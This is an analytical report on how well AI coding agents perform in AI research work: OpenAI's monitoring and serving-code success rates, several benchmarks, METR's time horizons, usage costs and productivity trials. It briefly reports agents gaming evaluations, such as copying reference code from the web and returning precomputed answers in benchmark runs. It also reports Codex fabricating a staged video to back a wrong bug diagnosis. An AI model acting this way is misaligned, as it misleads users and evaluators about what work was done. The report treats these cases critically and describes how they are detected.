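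Inference code itself provides some evidence for this. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI found that AI-written code for its Jalapeño chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Such code is easy to check, because an agent can compare its output with that of the existing code, time both, and try again. OpenAI also designed the chip to be predictable for AI to program. Agents can evidently handle inference code when the goal is clear and they can measure their progress.

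However, these results are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. OpenAI chose which parts to report and was promoting its own chip, and the figures don't apply to whole models. An agent that produced one excellent kernel after 20 poor ones could have contributed to the same result. OpenAI also says its team used Codex to get three models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance within two months. People and agents did this useful work together, so the agents' success rate without help could still be low.

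Monitoring isn't always easy to check either. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from mid-2025 in which Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial setup built to show the failure. Codex's next answer was right, and Luu still considered the exercise a big time saver. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the case shows why a diagnosis can be much harder to verify than a restarted run.

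A different explanation is that serving code requires knowledge that nobody has written down. In the caching example, perhaps only two engineers knew that old results had to be cleared after each update. An agent couldn't have learned this by searching the code.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. OpenAI's research infrastructure is also private, yet staff say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting it. OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. If private knowledge were the main obstacle, agents should struggle with troubleshooting too. Troubleshooting may be easier because it usually starts with an error message, so the agent knows where to look, whereas the missing line in the caching example produced no message.

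Companies can also write more of this knowledge down. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that stores instructions for agents alongside its code, so that Codex can gather context without an engineer pasting it in. If unwritten knowledge is a large part of the problem, agents should succeed more often on serving code as teams write more of it down, even without better models.

The number of requirements may matter more than any of them individually. If an agent had a 79% chance of meeting each of the six requirements in the caching example, and the chances were independent, it would meet all six in

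0.79⁶ = 24%

of cases. That this is so close to the published 25% is a coincidence, since a list of four requirements would have given 39% and a list of ten would have given 9%. But it shows that an agent could be just as reliable on each part of a serving task as it is on a whole monitoring task, and still need help three times out of four.

In practice the chances aren't independent, because an agent that can test a requirement can keep trying until it succeeds. It should then fail only on requirements that it can't test or doesn't know about. This makes the explanations based on checking, private knowledge and many requirements hard to separate, and all three probably contribute. Together they seem to explain the difference better than length alone, because they also fit the success of AI-written kernels, which have few requirements and quick tests.

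Code review may lower the rate for serving code further. Engineers normally read each other's changes before they go into use, and they often ask even experts for corrections. If a reviewer's comment on an agent's code counts as an intervention, many ordinary changes won't count as unaided successes. A monitoring session has no equivalent stage. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI also describes handing almost all review to other agents. If serving teams did the same, the unaided rate could rise simply because fewer people were commenting.

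### Does monitoring have a lower bar?

When nothing goes wrong in a training run, an agent monitoring it can succeed by correctly reporting no problem, whereas serving-code tasks always require the agent to produce something that works.

Suppose a monitor makes 100 checks, 10 of which involve a fault. A monitor that always answers "fine" is right 90% of the time but never finds a fault. A second monitor catches 8 of the 10 faults but raises a false alarm in 15 of the 90 healthy checks. It is right in 8 + 75 = 83 cases, so it scores lower. Almost anyone would still prefer the second monitor if each missed fault wastes six hours of training and each false alarm takes ten minutes of someone's time. The first monitor would then waste 60 hours of training, while the second would waste 12 hours of training and two and a half hours of a person's time.

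The published 79% could hide a similar problem. Suppose agents succeed in 98% of the monitoring tasks in which nothing goes wrong. Their success rate on the other tasks then depends on how common those uneventful tasks are.

| Share of monitoring tasks with no fault | Success rate on tasks with a fault |
|---|---|
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 22% |

If three quarters of the monitoring tasks had no faults, agents would do slightly worse on the tasks with faults than they do on serving code. The whole gap between the two jobs would then come from the tasks without faults.

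Nights when nothing goes wrong may be common. Meta's run had an unexpected stop about every three hours, so an eight-hour night without one would have been rare. But it used 16,384 GPUs, and most experiments are far smaller. If stops are proportional to the number of GPUs, a run on 256 of them would have about one every eight days, and 96% of eight-hour nights would pass without any. This estimate doesn't include loss spikes, bad data or reward hacking, which may be more frequent in experimental runs than in a carefully prepared large one.

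Still, avoiding false alarms all night is harder than avoiding one at a single check. An agent that looks at a run every ten minutes for ten hours makes 60 checks. If it has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, it will get through the night without one only 55% of the time. To do so 94% of the time, it needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. Agents that do this well are useful because people stop paying attention to a monitor that keeps waking them unnecessarily.

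A lower bar for success probably explains some of the gap, but how much depends on the share of tasks in which nothing was wrong with the run. Researchers may ask for help mainly when a run already looks suspicious. That share would then be small, and the 79% would be much more impressive.

### Data that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could learn a lot by breaking down the two rates and recording why people intervened.

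| Explanation | What the data would show if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Serving tasks are longer | The gap nearly disappears among tasks of the same length |
| Serving code is harder to check | Agents do far better on serving tasks that have a quick, realistic test |
| Serving code needs unwritten knowledge | Most corrections give the agent a fact it could not have looked up |
| Serving code has more requirements | Most corrections concern one missed requirement in otherwise good code |
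| Reviewers intervene more in serving code | Human engineers' changes also need correcting about as often |
| Monitoring has a lower bar | Success on monitoring falls sharply when a run has a fault |

Some of this requires an experiment, because tasks that come with good tests or notes may also be easier. Engineers could give agents the same serving tasks twice, once with written notes on how the system behaves and once without. They could then repeat the comparison with and without access to a realistic load test.

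To test monitoring, researchers could plant faults in small training runs by slowing down a machine, corrupting a batch of data or rewarding the wrong behavior. They would mix these with healthy runs and not tell the agents which were which. With 50 faulty runs, the margin of error on the share of faults caught would be at most about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an agent that catches most faults from one that usually answers "fine".

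## What controlled tests show about the same kinds of work

Controlled tests give every agent the same tasks, so they avoid a changing task mix. If agents did much worse on serving code than on monitoring in such tests, that would be good evidence that the gap comes from the work itself. Several recent tests cover serving code, but the tests of training mostly have agents speed up a run rather than monitor one.

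### Serving code

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks made from recent changes to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. For each task, an agent gets the code as it was before the change, an instruction that is typically about 200 words long, and up to three and a half hours. Hidden tests check that the new feature works and that nothing else has broken, and the agent's code must pass all of them. The median reference solution changes 553 lines in seven files.

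Williams and colleagues ran 11 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 75% on average, and the weakest model passed 35%. Opus 5 passed 70% of the tasks on all three attempts. The best scores are three times the 25% that OpenAI reported for its own serving code. The reference solutions show that the tasks can be done but not how long a person would need, so these scores can't be matched to OpenAI's time bands.

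The averages across all 11 models vary a lot with the kind of task.

| Tasks in SWE-Serve | Average pass rate, 11 models |
|---|---|
| Kernels, number formats and performance | 74.6% |
| Adding support for new models and hardware software | 42.9% |
| Tests cover one part of the serving system | 69.0% |
| Tests cover several parts | 47.7% |
| 19 tasks with live-server tests | 45.9% |
| The same 19 tasks, ignoring the live-server tests | 69.4% |

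A live-server test starts the server with the real model and sends it requests, as a user would. In one task, agents had to add support for a version of Gemma 4 that sends each token through 8 of its 128 "experts", or specialized parts. Of 33 attempts, 16 passed all the other tests but failed at least one live-server test.

Dropping any test makes a task easier to pass, so the rise from 45.9% to 69.4% overstates the effect specific to live servers. Williams and colleagues checked this on 12 of the tasks. Removing 38 live tests turned about 16 of 396 attempts from failures into passes on average, while removing 38 comparable tests of other kinds did so for eight. The difference in pass rates was about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

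Two other results are closer to the caching bug described earlier. Among tasks that needed a GPU, pass rates were 21 points lower when the tests checked information that the server keeps between operations, and 29 points lower when they checked operations that overlap in time, though only six tasks did the latter. The same two properties made little difference on DeepSWE, a test of general software engineering. Serving code therefore seems to have difficulties of its own, even if the best models now pass most of these tasks.

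Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ServerBench*, gave agents a bigger job. Each agent had eight hours to turn a minimal server into a complete one for a particular model and set of GPUs, and to decide how many sessions it should handle at once. The test then replayed recorded coding sessions, in which a request often has to wait for the answer to an earlier one. The score was

score = value of tokens delivered on time ÷ cost of GPU time

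A server that used $0.83 of GPU time to deliver $3.65 worth of tokens on time would score 4.40. Late answers earned nothing, so taking on more sessions helped only until the server slowed down. Claude Opus 5.5 tried 20 sessions at once, found that only 64% of the resulting value was delivered within the time limits, and stayed with 16.

Eleven models each built servers for three setups. Of the 33 results, 22 passed all the checks and 13 beat the baseline, which was the better score of SGLang and vLLM. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the largest margin, scoring 4.87 times the baseline on one setup. Only Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6 Astra beat the baseline on all three setups, and on one of them GPT 6 Astra's lead was only 1.48 to 1.47.

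These are impressive results for eight hours of work, but the comparison favors the agents. They could tailor a server to one model and one kind of traffic, while SGLang and vLLM have to handle many of both. Engineers given the same eight hours would be a fairer baseline, but Zhong and colleagues compared the agents only with existing software.

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026), an earlier test with a harder baseline, gave 15 agent setups two hours and one Nvidia H100 GPU to serve a model as fast as possible. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08 times the speed of a simple server, while a program that only searched through vLLM's settings for two hours reached 11.53 times. The agents knew the relevant techniques but tried very few of them. In the median run, the agent launched vLLM with only one set of non-default settings. The newer models in ServerBench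 experimented much more, but Zhong and colleagues didn't compare them with a settings search.

Progress has been quicker on kernels alone. *InferenceBench* cites a 2025 result from KernelBench, a test of writing GPU kernels, in which leading models beat the standard PyTorch versions less than 20% of the time. In SWE-Serve, agents now do best on kernel and performance work. The tests differ, so their results don't show how much agents have improved, but the 2025 result no longer fairly describes what agents can do.

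### Training

Many tests of training work reward speed because it is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a target loss in the least time. METR (2026) used a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, when it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. In November, METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, based mainly on Mythos 5.2's speedrun performance and information from Anthropic.

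In a second METR experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot on a single task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

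Agents in these tests have to launch training runs and read the results, so they do some monitoring. But the score depends on how fast the final run is. An agent that overlooked a faulty machine for an hour and then found a clever shortcut could still score very well.

*MLToolBench* (2026) comes closer to diagnosis. It gives agents 67 tools for inspecting data, checking code and examining experiments, including tools that detect when a training curve has stopped improving. When an agent failed a task, the developers built a tool to supply the missing evidence, ran the task again, and kept the tool if the agent got past the failure. This is a sensible way to build tools but a weak test of them, because an agent that fails once may succeed the next time by luck.

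*No Second Run* (2026), a field report from a large pretraining run, describes how agents helped a team diagnose five problems in about a month, when similar diagnoses could otherwise take months. That comparison comes from the team's experience, because nobody diagnosed the same five faults without agents. One problem involved weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters from growing too large, and showed up as abnormal trends in the numbers the model used to choose among its experts. The agents needed access to the metrics, code, settings and data together to trace faults like this.

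None of these tests produces a figure comparable to OpenAI's 79% for monitoring, so they can't confirm that agents are good at it, and they neither reproduce nor contradict the gap between monitoring and serving code. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, passed 75% of the tasks in SWE-Serve, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's 25% for serving code reflects a general inability to write such code. The low rate more likely reflects the particular serving tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, or what counts as unaided success there. For example, SWE-Serve uses at most one GPU per task and leaves out the coordination between many GPUs that serving a very large model requires. It also doesn't measure whether the engineers who maintain the code would accept the change.

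### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent works for two hours.

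METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that very long attempts affect less. Then it runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can take this form:

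chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any b. With a 12-hour horizon and b = 1, a model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The curve hides variation between tasks. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 50% can therefore include many tasks whose outcome is nearly certain.

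By early 2026 the best horizons were much longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements, and many of the tasks they added take people far longer than the originals. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The time horizon had previously doubled about every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 48 hours by October. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, it would still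 exceed 24 hours. These are extrapolations, but over a day is a reasonable estimate for the strongest models in late 2026.

The exact length is very uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. Even with the larger suite, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the main estimate. The tasks added in November improved coverage of long tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new ones.

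The human times are another weak point. METR averages only the successful attempts, and someone who gives up after ten hours might have needed 20 to finish. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated pace of improvement is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model.

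The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

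For task length to explain OpenAI's gap between monitoring and serving code, the average monitoring task would have to take a person about 20 minutes, by the rough calculation in the previous section. That calculation assumed that each halving of length makes a task easier. If OpenAI's tasks also get almost no easier below 30 minutes, length explains even less of the gap.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

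Some agents raise their scores without doing the work. In a pilot for SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues gave three models internet access, and all three looked up code from the actual SGLang changes they were supposed to write. For the main test, the team blocked the public web and SGLang's code repository, then checked the record of every attempt. Models may still have seen some of the public code during training.

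In *InferenceBench*, a judging agent looked for tricks such as returning answers prepared in advance or replacing the model with a smaller one. It flagged 11 of 180 runs. Another 117 passed the integrity check and a check on answer quality. Counting all 11 flagged runs as successes would have raised the pass rate from 65% to 71%. People audited 50 of the judge's decisions and found one missed violation and no wrongly flagged runs.

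METR uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs and rescore them. One successful exploit can change a time-horizon estimate substantially because there are few very long tasks.

The opposite problem is that when honest agents solve almost every task, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. Models are further from solving all of SWE-Serve, but the newest models tested on it came out in July.

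### Why test scores are higher than success rates at work

With a 24-hour horizon and b = 1, METR's curve would predict success on 89% of three-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's two time bands gives a rough workplace horizon. If typical tasks in the bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, agents would have succeeded unaided half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's four. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and changes in what researchers delegated could have affected both. Still, the workplace horizon seems much closer to the test results in how fast it grew than in how long it was.

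In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Horizons projected from models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such projections implied. The curve fitted to the two time bands also shows slow growth, from an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although both lengths are well outside the bands. Naam is right that a horizon of several days doesn't guarantee that an agent can do a colleague's work for several days. But this doesn't make METR's chart wrong, since it measures success on METR's tasks. Part of the 33-fold difference may also come from the projection.

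Much of the difference may come from whose working time is measured. METR's testers start with little context, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would be faster. If, for illustration, a contractor took five times as long as an insider, a 12-hour horizon in METR's terms would be only 2.4 hours of insider time, close to the workplace figure. A 48-hour horizon would need a ratio of about 20 to give the same result. At OpenAI, the insider's knowledge shortens the estimated human time, but the agent doesn't automatically have that knowledge.

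METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions, a clear goal and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

Interventions further lower the rate of unaided success in the workplace. In a test, an agent can spend its first 20 minutes on a bad idea, notice the mistake, start over and still get full credit. At work, a researcher may step in after five minutes, and the task no longer counts as unaided. OpenAI's agents might have finished some of their assisted tasks without help.

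Testing agents on an organization's own work removes some of these differences. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Those two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

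METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment, and models did far worse on it than on coding. They had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

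## How much researchers use the agents and what they say about them

OpenAI's researchers are using the agents more and more despite their uneven performance. In October 2026 the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. At the 90th percentile, daily use was worth $23,000, up 105% in a month. OpenAI wrote in September that the median researcher had made only modest use of agents at the start of the year.

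The list prices are the rates OpenAI publishes for outside developers who use its models through its API, so the $2,400 is roughly what an outside customer would have paid for the same use.

### From August to October

| Daily use per researcher at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | About $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $11,200 | $23,000 |

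The September values are calculated from October's values and the reported increases. The August and October figures seem to measure the same thing, although one describes the middle of a month and the other a whole month. In about two months, then, the median roughly quadrupled and the 90th percentile more than tripled.

Use was growing rapidly well before August. In an account of how its departments use Codex, OpenAI reported that researchers' median use in June was 56 times higher than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. OpenAI measured use by the number of tokens the models produced, so a switch to more expensive models can't by itself explain the increase.

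The runtime figures are harder to compare because the October average may include weekends. In mid-August the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. For October, The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. If "per day" means per working day, runtime grew by a factor of about 1.8. But agents also run on weekends. If OpenAI averaged over all seven days and researchers worked five, 5.7 agent-workdays per day would equal about 8 per human workday, and runtime would have grown by a factor of about 2.6.

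On either reading, runtime probably grew more slowly than the list-price value, so an hour of agent time seems to have become more expensive, perhaps because researchers chose pricier models or the agents used more tokens per hour. This inference is rough because the runtime figure is an average and the dollar figures are percentiles.

The Rundown AI also calls the 5.7 agent-workdays an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting level of about half an agent-workday. Total agent runtime at OpenAI was still below total human labor before June, so that level probably dates from the spring or earlier.

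The average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day may be higher than what a typical researcher uses, because a few heavy users can raise it. Someone who keeps ten agents running around the clock uses 30 agent-workdays a day. If one researcher in ten did that and the rest used three agent-workdays each, the average would be 5.7.

Over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once at the peak of an average day. In September, OpenAI's count included subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task. If it still does, a researcher could reach four with a single request that an agent splits into several parts. The peak may also last only a few minutes.

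### Why list-price value is neither cost nor output

Several press reports treated the dollar figures as money spent. Fortune (2026) described the $600 in August as "computing costs", and the page title of Udinmwen's article calls the $23,000 "compute bills". The article's description also says researchers use "up to" $23,000 a day, although a tenth of them use more.

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and The Rundown AI pointed out that the August figures don't include what the company pays internally. A list price normally covers some of the cost of developing the model and perhaps a profit, as well as the chips and electricity for one request, so the direct cost of the researchers' use may be well below $2,400.

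The true cost of running the agents depends on what else the chips could be doing. If OpenAI is short of chips and turns away paying customers to run agents for its researchers, it loses the money those customers would have paid, and the true cost could be close to the list price. If the chips would otherwise sit idle at night, the cost is little more than the electricity.

List prices are a better guide to what outsiders would pay. At $2,400 a day per researcher, a university team of ten would spend $6 million over 250 working days. Companies that develop frontier models can afford to try ways of working that few other research groups could.

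The list-price value is also a poor measure of how much the agents achieve. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributed the rise to more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models behave and in the agents' harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides what text it sees at each step.

A more efficient harness can make researchers' use of agents look much smaller, even when the agents get the same work done. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to fix a bug and reads 50,000 tokens of code and earlier results at each step, or five million tokens in total. A better harness might cut this to 20,000 tokens a step, or two million in total. At $5 per million tokens, the value of the agent's reading would fall from $25 to $10, with the same bug fixed. An agent that repeats the same steps all night without making progress has the opposite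 effect and makes use look larger.

Runtime has similar problems. For example, an agent that watches a training run for ten hours adds 1.25 agent-workdays if OpenAI counts the waiting between checks, even if the checks take only a few minutes. Some of the growth in runtime may come from researchers giving agents more monitoring to do.

There is already some sign that use is growing faster than results. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) read OpenAI's charts as showing that use had risen 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled out.

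### What researchers would give up to keep the agents

To find out how much the agents are worth to the people who use them, OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent was willing to lose either 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI reports that the trade was for three months of access.

The headcount answer implies a rough estimate of productivity. Suppose a team of ten would be equally happy with six people and the agents or ten people without them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents multiply each person's output by

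1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 1.67

The same calculation for compute gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 1.43. The two answers differ partly because output isn't proportional to either resource. A team that loses 30% of its compute can drop its least promising experiments first, and a team that loses people may waste less time on meetings. If output grew only with the square root of team size, so that four times as many people produced twice as much, the headcount answer would imply a factor of 1.29.

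The respondents gave a smaller percentage of compute than of headcount, so they seem to regard losing a tenth of their compute as worse than losing a tenth of their colleagues. That is plausible in a field where people often wait for chips. The difference also suggests that agents substitute better for people than for chips, because an agent can write an experiment's code but still needs chips to run it.

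These numbers depend heavily on what respondents imagined. One person may have compared frontier agents with last year's agents, and another with having no AI at all. The three-month period also favors the agents, because a team can postpone hiring, training new colleagues and long projects for that long, but not for years. A researcher who has organized their work around agents would also suffer more from losing them suddenly than from never having had them.

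The trade was also hypothetical. A manager who really had to choose four colleagues to send away might value the agents less. Politeness could have led respondents to understate the agents' value, since people may not like to write that half their team is worth less than software. The company that ran the survey sells these agents, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

Other AI users have given similar estimates. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR asked about value because people often think of speed, which can exaggerate the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but if the project hardly needed one, the researcher's work is not much more valuable. Both METR's and OpenAI's surveys rely on people's impressions of how they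 would have worked without AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the interviews add

In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained about "AI slop", meaning AI output that looks plausible but is poor quality. They also criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. This fits METR's November tests, in which models did well at coding but designed evaluations that the researchers didn't find useful.

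Slop becomes a bigger problem as agents do more. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of running time. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking the results would have less than three minutes for each hour an agent had worked. Much of that time, such as a quiet night of monitoring, needs no checking, but a faulty analysis can be as long and well presented as a good one. Someone has to read it closely to find the mistake, which takes time the agent was supposed to save.

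OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining. This might mean agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labor, which would be an important step from research intern toward researcher.

However, the first statement is about who came up with a sample of ideas, while the second is about who helped with certain insights. Suppose a researcher asks Codex to compare 300 small training runs, and the resulting table shows that one source of data helps small models but harms larger ones. The researcher notices this and removes the data. Codex helped generate the insight, but the researcher chose the question and saw what the answer meant. Another researcher might call this a human idea. Without a description of what Codex contributed to GPT-6.2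 Astra, it is hard to say how much changed between the two models.

One researcher who sees the agents' work every day had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas. This is one person's forecast, and it is consistent with the complaints about the agents' judgment, because a researcher can find today's agents poor at choosing ideas and still expect them to improve quickly.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

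People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, as METR showed in a randomized controlled trial from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. Most tasks could be finished in an hour or two. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

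The trial covered 246 tasks. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Such projects have large codebases that their developers know well, so an AI tool has to be very good to save them time.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

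We can infer little about OpenAI's researchers in late 2026 from the 19% figure, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker and the developers weren't running teams of agents overnight. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measurements is still relevant, because better tools don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. An agent spares its user a lot of typing and searching, so the work may feel faster even when waiting for the agent and correcting its mistakes use up the time saved.

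METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with it.

| Developers | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
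| Second trial, 47 new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

The returning developers appear to have gone from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving, and some posts online announced an 18% productivity boost. Bowley objected that METR had not claimed this. Both intervals from the second trial include 100 minutes, which would mean no effect. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

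Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four, or 31% overall. If the developer leaves those four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If those were the slowest tasks, the average time without AI was too low.

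The time spent on a task also became hard to measure. A developer may give an agent a task, work on something else for 50 minutes, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task took an hour from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's attention. This rarely came up in the first trial, but it would come up constantly at OpenAI, where most researchers have several agents running at some point in the day.

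METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates of the speedup were likely a lower bound. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some who would have worked without AI for more money.

The refusals are evidence of how much people value these tools, because these developers, unlike the respondents to OpenAI's survey, gave up money by refusing. But they may have refused partly because working with AI is more pleasant. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another was reluctant to join because "I really like using AI!" OpenAI's researchers may also want to keep their agents for reasons beyond how much research they get done.

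METR listed several ways to avoid the problem, including short, intensive experiments with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same task. Its later pilot with a fine-tuning script used the same task for everyone. It also gave every participant an AI model, which removed the main reason for refusing.

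## Whether more agent work yields more research progress

If agents save researchers time on some tasks, the overall effect on research depends on how long it takes to check the agents' work, what other work researchers do, and whether they have enough chips. Arithmetic can show how much each factor matters, though OpenAI's published figures include only some of the inputs.

### When delegating saves time

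A researcher who does a task alone spends time T on it. A researcher who delegates it spends time r on writing the request and checking the result, and has to do the task anyway if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes r + (1 − p)T on average. It saves time when

r + (1 − p)T < T

which simplifies to

r < pT

At OpenAI's published rates, requesting and checking the work must take less than 79% of the time a person would need to do a monitoring task, and less than 25% for a serving-code task. If the task would take a person three hours, the limits are 2 hours 22 minutes for monitoring and 45 minutes for serving code.

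Monitoring should pass this test easily, since a researcher can usually read an agent's overnight report in a few minutes. Serving code is less certain to pass. A reviewer with 45 minutes to check a change of 553 lines, the median size in the SWE-Serve benchmark, has about five seconds per line.

The formula assumes that a task the agent doesn't finish alone is a complete loss, which is often too harsh. Suppose that rescuing such a task takes c times as long as doing it from scratch. The condition becomes

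r < [1 − (1 − p)c]T

| Time to rescue a task, compared with doing it from scratch | Limit for monitoring | Limit for serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 90% | 63% |
| The same | 79% | 25% |
| A quarter longer | 74% | 6% |

The time a rescue takes hardly matters for monitoring, but it matters more than anything else for serving code. If a rescue takes a third longer than starting from scratch, delegating can't save time even when checking takes no time. OpenAI's researchers keep delegating serving code, which suggests that they find rescues fairly quick. This is only weak evidence, though, because METR's 2025 trial found that developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

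Mistakes that get past the check also take up time later. Suppose a three-hour serving task takes 20 minutes to request and check, and delegating it saves 25 minutes on average. If one such task in 50 leaves behind a bug that later takes someone 24 hours to find, that adds an average of 29 minutes per task, which is more than delegating saves.

### From hours saved to faster research

Suppose that researchers spend 10% of their time monitoring runs and 20% writing serving code. These shares are invented. If agents took over 79% of the first and 25% of the second, and nobody had to check their work, they would save

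0.10 × 79% + 0.20 × 25% = 12.9%

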